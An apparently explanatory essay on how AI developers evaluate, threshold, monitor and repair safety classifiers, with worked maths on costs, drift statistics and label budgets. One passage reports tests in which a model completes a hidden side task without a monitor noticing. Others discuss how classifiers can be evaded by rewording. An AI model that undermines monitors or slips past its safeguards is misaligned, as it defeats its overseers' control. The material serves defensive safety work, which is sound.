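The same model can do more with more time, more attempts or better instructions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which divides an attack on a browser component into 16 steps. The model completed 11.80 steps on average, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

Repeated attempts can have a much larger effect. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is

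$$1-(1-0.10)^{12}\approx 0.72$$

OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. This is reasonable when an attacker can see at once whether an exploit works, but less so for a laboratory protocol, where someone with 12 different answers might not know which one is right.

Developers sometimes assume that a result carries over to a higher-effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a "pro" setting that uses more parallel computation to answer a question. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests in this setting because it considered the ordinary results "strong proxies". That may well be true for refusals of plainly harmful requests, but it is harder to assume for capability, since the extra computation is meant to improve answers.

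METR made a similar assumption when it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to copy itself and survive without human help, or speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It relied partly on OpenAI's statement that the company knew of no prompting technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. If someone later found one, METR's conclusions would need to be reassessed even if the model had not changed.

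### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Both have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a capability test of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off shows what Fable 5.1 could do if its safeguards failed.

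In one cyber test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1. That model's classifiers fired on all the cyber capability tests, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore reasons that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This holds for people who ask openly, but someone who gets past the classifiers would gain access to the abilities measured in Mythos 5.1. The claim therefore depends on separate tests of how hard the classifiers are to evade.

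Those classifiers work in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a second model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, leaving no measurable room for improvement. Such a test can't detect low failure rates. If it contained 300 examples and the classifiers caught them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. Attackers could also word their requests differently from those in the test.

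Anthropic estimated false positives for Fable 5.1's classifier by sampling cyber-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The classifier blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, though more than Opus 5's. The ranking is informative because all three classifiers were tested on traffic from the same source. But people may bring harder security work to a stronger model, so Fable 5.1's users could see a different block rate.

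OpenAI published more exact figures for ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards, which also have two stages:

| Stage | Task | True-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Find biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous biology content, on hard examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that it would catch at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. This rule fixes the true-positive rate and lets the false-positive rate vary, the reverse of a false-alarm budget. If $\pi$ is the share of content that concerns biology, the false-positive rate is

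$$\text{FPR}=\text{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Based on the published figures, the first stage's false-alarm rate would be about 0.35% if 1% of content concerned biology and 3.8% if 10% did. OpenAI doesn't give that share, so readers can't calculate the actual rate. A false alarm only sends content to the second stage, but content that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

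Multiplying the two true-positive rates to get 80% for the whole system would be wrong. The monitor's test set included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so its 83.8% rate probably understates performance on ordinary traffic. Neither rate includes ChatGPT agent's own refusals, which stop some dangerous answers before they reach the monitor.

A monitor can change between two evaluations. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in up to 15% of runs against the monitor in use at the time of its risk report. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor and succeeded in 22% of runs with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview had been. That conclusion applies to each model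 paired with its own monitor, and it would not hold if Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with the older monitor.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model, is also a safeguard. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better in tests on Anthropic's own chat site, where the prompt includes safety instructions. A company that builds a product on the bare model and writes its own prompt can't assume the same results. Developers also need to correct published results when safeguards change. For example, Anthropic revised the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to describe a new safeguard and removed a footnote about the models' alignment under the old one.

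### New users and access tiers

A classifier that sees only text often can't tell legitimate security work from an attack. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing exploits and breaking into systems to test them fall into the high-risk dual-use group. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in that group differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation.

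Vetting supplies some of that information. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
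| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Some requests are off limits in every tier, including requests for help with mass data destruction or extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI planned a similar split in biology, where trusted users would get detailed answers on dual-use topics but the system would still block help with weapons.

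The policy changes when a classifier moves from public access to one of these tiers. An approved red team is allowed to request an exploit, which would be a violation for a member of the public, so a developer has to relabel its test items for each tier. Identity checks should also lower the share of requests that violate the policy.

Suspicion won't fall equally across requests. A verified employer and a signed authorisation make an exploit request much less suspicious, but they do little to justify a request for extortion software. Using a single intercept for the whole tier would therefore make the extortion request look too safe.

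The people who use the access may also differ from the people who applied. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, and anyone who steals a user's password gets that user's access. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, among other controls. It also requires separate approval for each service or product that a vetted company offers to its own customers. It doesn't yet approve products that let those customers, who would be a new and unvetted population, prompt the model directly.

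Vetting users in one field provides little information about them in another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The cyber classifier would then screen biologists' requests, which may include unusual scientific code, so its false-positive rate would need to be measured again. OpenAI's uplift test of ChatGPT agent also doesn't measure the uplift from OpenAI's trusted tier, because the novices in the test used the version with full safeguards.

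Anthropic generally retains data from this programme's users to monitor misuse, so it should be able to label a random sample of their requests. But exempt organisations can use the programme without data retention. If their work differs from that of other users, a harm rate measured on the retained data won't apply to them.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Once the probabilities are right for a tier, the company still has to decide at what probability to block. Let $C$ be the cost of blocking a harmless request and $L$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and passing it has an expected cost of $pL$. Blocking is cheaper when

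$$(1-p)\,C<p\,L\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>p^*=\frac{C}{C+L}$$

Only the ratio of the costs matters, because the odds at the threshold, $p^*/(1-p^*)$, equal $C/L$. These invented examples show how the threshold changes:

| Situation | $C$ | $L$ | Threshold $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Vetted users, for whom a wrong block costs ten times as much | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
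| The same users, if a miss also costs twice as much | 10 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| The same users, for requests that could lead to mass destruction | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

A wrong block can easily harm a vetted user more than a casual one. It might stop a security team while its network is under attack, while a casual user only has to rephrase a question. Sending flagged requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them makes a wrong block less harmful, which is a reason to flag more requests. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is half as bad for the user as no answer, $C$ falls by half, and the best threshold for general users falls to about 0.05%.

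Vetting can lower or raise $L$. Investigators can trace a verified user more easily, which may limit the damage. But a malicious insider at a security firm has skills and access that an anonymous amateur lacks, and could do more harm with the same answer. The last row of the table suggests that a developer might keep some bans in every tier because even a tiny remaining chance of harm justifies a block if a miss is bad enough.

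The effects of prevalence and of the weight given to wrong blocks multiply. Suppose vetting divides the odds of harm by 20 for a certain kind of request. A request that scored 2% in the public product now has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The company subtracts about 3.0 from each score's log-odds and applies the new 1% threshold. On the uncorrected scale, this is the same as raising the threshold from 0.1% to about 17%, a 200-fold increase in odds, with a factor of 20 from the lower prevalence and a factor of 10 from the greater weight given to wrong blocks.

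Mixing up the two scales causes errors in both directions. If the company applies the 1% threshold to the old scores, it will block the request scored at 2%, although its true risk is only 0.1%. If the company corrects the scores and also raises the threshold to 17%, it will pass requests with a true risk of 10%.

### Commercial reasons for moving a threshold

A company might raise its threshold because customers complain, a competitor blocks less, or the company wants to release a product sooner. This can be justified, since wrong blocks do damage. But raising the threshold changes only what the company does with the scores. Calling it recalibration suggests that labels from the new users showed the old scores were too high.

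Suppose 100,000 requests each have a correctly estimated 0.5% chance of being harmful. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.1% to 1% lets them all through, including about 500 harmful ones. If each wrong block has weight $C=1$ and each miss has weight $L=999$, the change avoids wrong blocks with a total weight of 99,500 but adds misses with a total weight of 499,500. If $C=10$ instead, the avoided wrong blocks have a total weight of 995,000 and the change is worthwhile. With $L$ fixed, the higher threshold is justified only if $C$ is above about 5, and better calibration can't determine $C$.

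Anthropic has been fairly open about such choices. It describes an adjustable "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be sure of catching harmful ones. At Fable 5's launch, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and it later said that narrowing the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber capabilities. Anthropic presents these decisions as trade-offs, but it gives no figures for $C$ or $L$, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is the right size.

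The threshold also depends on whose harm the company counts. Wrong blocks annoy paying customers, while much of the harm from a miss falls on people who never used the product. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a wrong block, but the company expects to bear only 99 times as much, the threshold that minimises harm to the company for general users is 1% instead of 0.1%. The example above gave the same 1% threshold for vetted users, but here nobody has been vetted and a wrong block does no more harm than before.

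## How can a deployed classifier be monitored, and what should trigger an update?

A company that has fitted its classifier to new users also has to notice when those users change. Labels would show this, but they cost money and sometimes arrive late. If a bank lends to 100 people with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it has to wait a year to find out whether about five of them default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains how banks check in the meantime whether current customers still resemble the ones they used to build the model. A company can run the same kind of check on all its traffic and save its labels for when something seems to have changed.

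### What a company can watch without labels

The usual measure in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts customers into bands by score, or by a trait such as income. It then compares the share of customers in each band when it built the model, $q_j$, with the share now, $p_j$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (p_j-q_j)\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 means the population has changed substantially. This rule works badly when harm is rare. Suppose a safety classifier used to flag 0.1% of traffic and now flags 1%. With two bands, flagged and unflagged, the PSI is only 0.02, although reviewers have ten times as much work. Significance tests have the opposite problem on large samples, where they can detect changes too small to matter.

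The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bands. For every possible score $s$, it compares the share of recent items that score $s$ or less with the same share in a reference sample, and takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_s\,|F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{reference}}(s)|$$

A rise in flags from 0.1% to 1% creates a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. With two samples of 100 scores from the same population, chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 percentage points over half the time.

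Both measures miss any change that doesn't change the scores. If a new kind of harmful request gets the same low scores as harmless chat, neither measure changes. The average score is an even weaker signal, because opposite changes can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank in which one trait shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, so the average predicted risk stays the same.

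A company can also monitor embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. These can reveal a new topic even when the classifier's scores for it look ordinary. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that compares batches of medical data, such as successive months, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The library can handle text that the user has already converted to embeddings. It compresses several inputs into at most three dimensions to make the results easy to plot, so it can miss changes in the information it discards. Embeddings also react to harmless changes, such as a new greeting at the start of every message.

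Another option is to have a second model estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong, then average these probabilities to estimate the classifier's error rate. The estimate is correct if the second model is well calibrated on current traffic, but a change in the users can destroy that calibration. In the earlier example of a medical assistant, a second model fitted to the old users would predict about 38 misses among low-scoring requests with a professional claim, whereas reviewers found 190.

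None of these monitors can detect a change in what identical texts mean, for the reason given earlier. They can also raise an alarm when only the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs credit checks on everyone for marketing. This adds a credit enquiry to every customer's file, so a model that counts enquiries rates them all as riskier. A software update that adds a standard sentence to every prompt could have a similar effect on a guard model.

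### Changed scores and lost accuracy

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Each test fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts, then 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English) or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200. The four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions made 800 tests in total.

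The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the tests, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream of harmless prompts. With the smaller window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The other 106 tests failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the harmless stream, and the monitor never missed a change entirely.

This is much less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the traffic switched from harmless to mostly harmful at once. A classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would set off the alarm, while one that wrongly gave them low scores might not. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The difference is especially clear in one of the five conditions, which hid harmful passages in long texts. The software cut every text to 1,000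 characters, so two-thirds of the texts that the classifiers scored contained only harmless padding. The monitor still succeeded in 143 of 160 tests, perhaps because the padding looked unusual.

Real changes are usually smaller. In a simulation based on one classifier's scores, the KS monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of the traffic was of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4%, but it took about 930 prompts. If harmful requests rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, they would still make up well below 4% of traffic.

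False alarms are a bigger problem on varied traffic. Leong set an alarm threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset, then tested it on harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong calls this production traffic, but it was a constructed mixture, and Leong tested only one classifier. The test may also understate the rise, because Leong had first removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing.

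Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden at scale. In the main experiment, the monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams across the four classifiers. At 2%, a product with 100,000 prompts a day would have about four false alarms daily. The monitor needed 32 prompts on average to detect Singlish requests with one classifier and 94 with Llama Guard 3, so a threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another.

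Leong also tested an automatic response to alarms. The system used conformal prediction and aimed for prediction sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time. After an alarm, it reweighted old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic. This had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. A domain classifier had separated the old and new embeddings perfectly, so every old example received the smallest permitted weight, 0.1, and giving every example the same weight leaves the sample unchanged.

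The system gave no sign that this had happened. A standard check, the effective sample size, even had its best possible value:

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(300\times 0.1)^2}{300\times 0.1^2}=300$$

This value meant that no reweighting had taken place, although with 300 old examples it would normally mean that the reweighting had lost no information. For Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks, only about 56% of the sets contained the correct label. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions first raised this to 88.5%, but Leong confirmed such a recovery only for jailbreaks. The old examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and reweighting inputs isn't designed to correct that change.

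### A maintenance loop with a label budget

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) presents a system that connects a monitor to repairs. After a guard model gives its verdict on a prompt and reply, a probe uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that the verdict breaks the deployer's written policy. Separate probes handle "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing harm, and "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking something harmless. If the estimated chance of error exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

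The probes helped even before any change in traffic. Across three guard models and two datasets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guard models had passed. The change in the false positive rate ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

The monitor counts how often the probes mark a verdict as doubtful. Suppose they mark 5% of verdicts as doubtful in normal traffic, and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each doubtful verdict adds $\log(0.10/0.05)=0.69$ to a running total, and every other verdict subtracts 0.054, but the total can't fall below zero. In normal traffic, the total would fall by about 1.7 per 100 verdicts on average without that limit, so it stays low. If the share of doubtful verdicts doubles, the total rises by about 2.1 per 100 verdicts on average and eventually crosses the alarm threshold.

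To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu mixed a new category of requests, such as fraud or disinformation, into ordinary traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then about 420 of the new items would have arrived. The guard model missed harm in 10% to 41% of them, depending on the category, so roughly 40 to 170 would have passed undetected.

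The probes weren't clearly better at this than a simple KS monitor on the guard model's scores, which also detected every change. The KS monitor detected the changes slightly later, at 13.4%, but had no false alarms on 90 clean streams, compared with 14 for the probes. The probes' main advantage is that a company can repair them.

After an alarm, the company labels 300 items from current traffic and uses them to refit the probes. It does not change the guard model. It then tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. The repair passes if the true-positive rate is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is at most 5 points above. If the repair fails, the company labels 300 more items and tries again, making at most four attempts in total and using at most 1,500 labels. Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in a successful repair, 64 of them at the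 first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600.

Some of the 79 successful repairs may not have been needed. The true-positive rate rose in 44 of them, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points. A repair that changed nothing could pass if performance had never fallen by more than 5 points. Chance could also affect which repairs passed, because the true-positive rate measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. When Sandoval and Topcu repeated the experiment with as many labels as the dataset could provide, 87 episodes ended in a repair, but three of the original 79 did not.

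If no repair passes, the company fine-tunes the guard model itself. Sandoval and Topcu tried this once, on an episode that had failed with 3,720 labels. Fine-tuning raised the guard model's true-positive rate from 76% to 83%, but its false-positive rate exceeded the limit in four of five training runs. Refitting the probes on the fine-tuned model fixed that. However, on a larger test set, the original guard model with refitted probes also passed, with a true-positive rate less than one point lower, so fine-tuning had looked necessary only because the first test set was small.

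All of these figures use a language model's judgement as the ground truth. GPT-5-Nano labelled every item using the policy, and it disagreed with the datasets' human labels on 7% to 8% of them. The probes learned to match GPT-5-Nano's labels, including those that differed from the human ones. On the guard model WildGuard's own training dataset, the probes lowered WildGuard's agreement with human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. If a judge misses some kind of harm, the repair will teach the probes to miss it too, and an audit by the same judge will not detect the problem.

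The label budget also depends on harm being common. In the fine-tuning episode, 47 of the 300 test items were unsafe. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would usually contain no unsafe items. Sampling by score helps least with the unsafe items the classifier misses, which are the ones a repair is supposed to fix. The full loop was also tested on only one guard model and one English dataset, with artificial changes in traffic.

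### Frequent testing can lead to worse updates

The lung-transplant study described earlier shows what can happen when a company checks for updates on a schedule. Schnellinger and colleagues applied closed testing to the survival model 24 times, once a quarter for six years. They also tried waiting longer between tests, so that each test had more new data. The table shows how often the procedure chose each update:

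| New data per test | No update | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 quarters | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 quarters | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 quarters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of update seems to depend on the amount of data in each test as well as on the patients. When Schnellinger and colleagues kept testing every quarter but added one older quarter of data to each test, the number of refits fell from five to none. When they added three older quarters, the number returned to five.

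Quarterly closed testing had benefits, but it left the model with an AUROC of 0.575, compared with 0.603 for a model that was never updated and 0.605 for one that got a new intercept every quarter. Its predictions were also far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.12, compared with 0.76 for the model with new intercepts. A full refit had to estimate 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, so a refit couldn't estimate the effect of that predictor.

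Schnellinger and colleagues suggest that with so little data, closed testing may also have missed some updates that the model needed. Waiting longer between updates does not fully solve this, since most strategies had worse calibration when updated every two years than when updated yearly. Recalibration worked best with frequent updates, and adding older data changed its results little.

The comparison suggests a simpler update that Sandoval and Topcu didn't test. Their loop refits probes with thousands of weights after every alarm. Given the small median gain, fitting only a new intercept for each probe might have done nearly as well with fewer labels. However, a company can act on its labels much sooner than a hospital can. The clinical study updated the model with one quarter's outcomes and tested it on the next quarter's patients, but in practice doctors would have had to wait a year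 to learn who had survived.

### Enforcement changes the users and the labels

Both AI experiments used a stream of requests fixed in advance, so blocking one request had no effect on the next. Real users respond to being blocked. Suppose a product blocks requests that have more than a 1.5% chance of being harmful, and one topic receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The classifier wrongly blocks some of the harmless requests, and half of the legitimate users leave while the attackers stay. The topic now has 4,950 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, so the harm rate has roughly doubled to about 2%, which is above the blocking threshold.

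If the company correctly fits a new intercept for this topic, many requests that used to pass will exceed the threshold. More legitimate users will then leave while the number of attacks stays at 100, so the next update will raise the scores again. Each update makes the predictions accurate, but together the updates drive legitimate users away. To notice this, the company has to track the number of harmful requests as well as their share.

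Suspending accounts can make harmful requests rarer until the same people open new accounts and change their wording. A monitor may raise an alarm when requests fall and again when they rise. The company should therefore record when it suspends accounts or changes a threshold, and compare those dates with the dates of its alarms.

Enforcement also affects which labels a company gets. Reviewers mostly see flagged items, which introduces the bias described earlier. Appeals come only from people whose requests the classifier blocked, so they reveal false positives but not misses. If the company retrains the classifier on its own blocks as examples of harm, the new version will repeat the old one's mistakes and still look accurate against those labels. A small random sample of all traffic avoids most of these problems, as long as reviewers label it without seeing the classifier's verdict and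 keep doing so even when there is no alarm.

Repairs can weaken the monitor too. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories of harm in turn and, after each repair, added the latest category to what the monitor treated as normal traffic. In two of five such series, a later category raised no alarm, although it had always raised one when introduced into clean traffic. In one of these two series, earlier attacks by then made up more than half of the "normal" traffic. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell how much harm the system was missing.

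Leong recommends a reference sample that moves with the traffic, because a fixed one will eventually raise alarms about harmless changes. But a moving reference can miss a slow increase in harm, because the reference shifts along with it. A company can keep both, using recent traffic to detect sudden changes and a sample from before the first repair to measure the total change. Banks already make the second kind of comparison when they compare current customers with those whose data they used to build a model.

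### Triggers for each size of update

An alarm from a monitor without labels should lead to an investigation before any update. The company first checks whether it caused the change itself, for example with a new logging format, model version or round of suspensions. If not, it labels a sample of recent traffic with known selection probabilities. The labels then determine the update:

| What the company finds | What to change |
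|---|---|
| Too many false positives on harmless items, with scores used only for blocking | The threshold |
| Harm differs from predictions by a similar factor in every large topic | The intercept |
| Predictions are also too extreme or too close together, in the same way across topics | The intercept and slope |
| One topic or language has its own error, but the classifier still ranks items well within it | A separate intercept for that group |
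| The classifier misses a kind of harm at every acceptable threshold | The model or its inputs |
| The written policy is different | The labels first, then whatever they show to be necessary |

A company can also re-estimate the intercept on a regular schedule, as in the lung-transplant study. How often should depend on the number of harmful examples it finds. With 25, chance could easily explain any change in the intercept smaller than about 0.4, and an increase of that size raises the odds of harm by half. A company that finds 25 harmful items a quarter can check the intercept quarterly, but that is too few to justify retraining the model.

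Larger updates need a stricter test before release. The new version should do better than the current one on fresh items, since a rule that only forbids a large decline would allow useless updates. To measure a true-positive rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a company needs roughly 250 harmful examples. If it has fewer, it can keep the current classifier and send content on the affected topic to human reviewers while it collects more.

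Some events should trigger action without any statistics. A single confirmed miss that could contribute to mass casualties is enough to restrict the topic at once, and the company can lift the restriction after testing a fix. The company plans new tools and access tiers itself, so it should label examples and test the classifier before launch instead of waiting for an alarm.
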